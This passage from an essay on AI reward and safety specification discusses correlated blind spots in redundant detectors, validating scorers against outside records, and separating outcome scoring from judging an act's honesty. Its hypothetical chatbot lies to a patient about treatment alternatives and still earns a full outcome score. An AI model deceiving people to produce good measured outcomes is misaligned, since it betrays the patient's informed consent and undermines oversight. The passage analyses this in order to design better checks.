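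As with ensembles of reward models, using two different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about backup components. If two detectors each miss 1% of dangers and fail independently, both miss the same danger only 0.01% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, that rate could be as high as 1%.

A better safeguard is to test each part against something outside both models. Checking against hospital records can catch a wrong harm rate even if the scorer shares the mistake, and patients can say how bad the harm is without knowing how often it occurs. WM-PPO does something similar when it tests its scores against real results. These checks work for outcomes that are common and arrive soon. For rare disasters, records and people's experience may both provide too little evidence.

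### Values about the act itself

Some values concern what someone does, not only what results. Suppose a chatbot persuades a patient to take treatment B by falsely claiming that there are no alternatives, and the patient recovers. A scorer that is given only the outcome, "the patient recovers", gives this the same score of 1 as an honest recommendation. The loan experiment in the MONA paper had the same problem, because a decision could be correct according to the data and still depend on the applicant's nationality.

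The description given to the scorer can include the act as well as the outcome, as in "the chatbot lied and the patient recovered". Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow a specification to require that an AI be truthful. But applying such a rule takes facts that only a world model can supply. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, and consent depends on what the patient knew. Even a scorer with sound standards for consent will approve the wrong treatment if the description incorrectly includes the doctor explaining the risks.

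Showing the scorer the act also lets it make its own forecasts. If it reads that the chatbot recommended treatment A and has learned that A is risky, it may lower its rating of a patient who recovered. The evaluator would then count the risk twice, because the world model's probabilities already include it. A developer can reduce this double counting by using two scorers. One rates the patient's health without seeing the advice. The other reads the advice, what the chatbot believed and what the patient knew, and judges only whether the chatbot was honest. Someone must then decide how much dishonesty, if any, a better recovery rate can justify, since the world model can't determine that.
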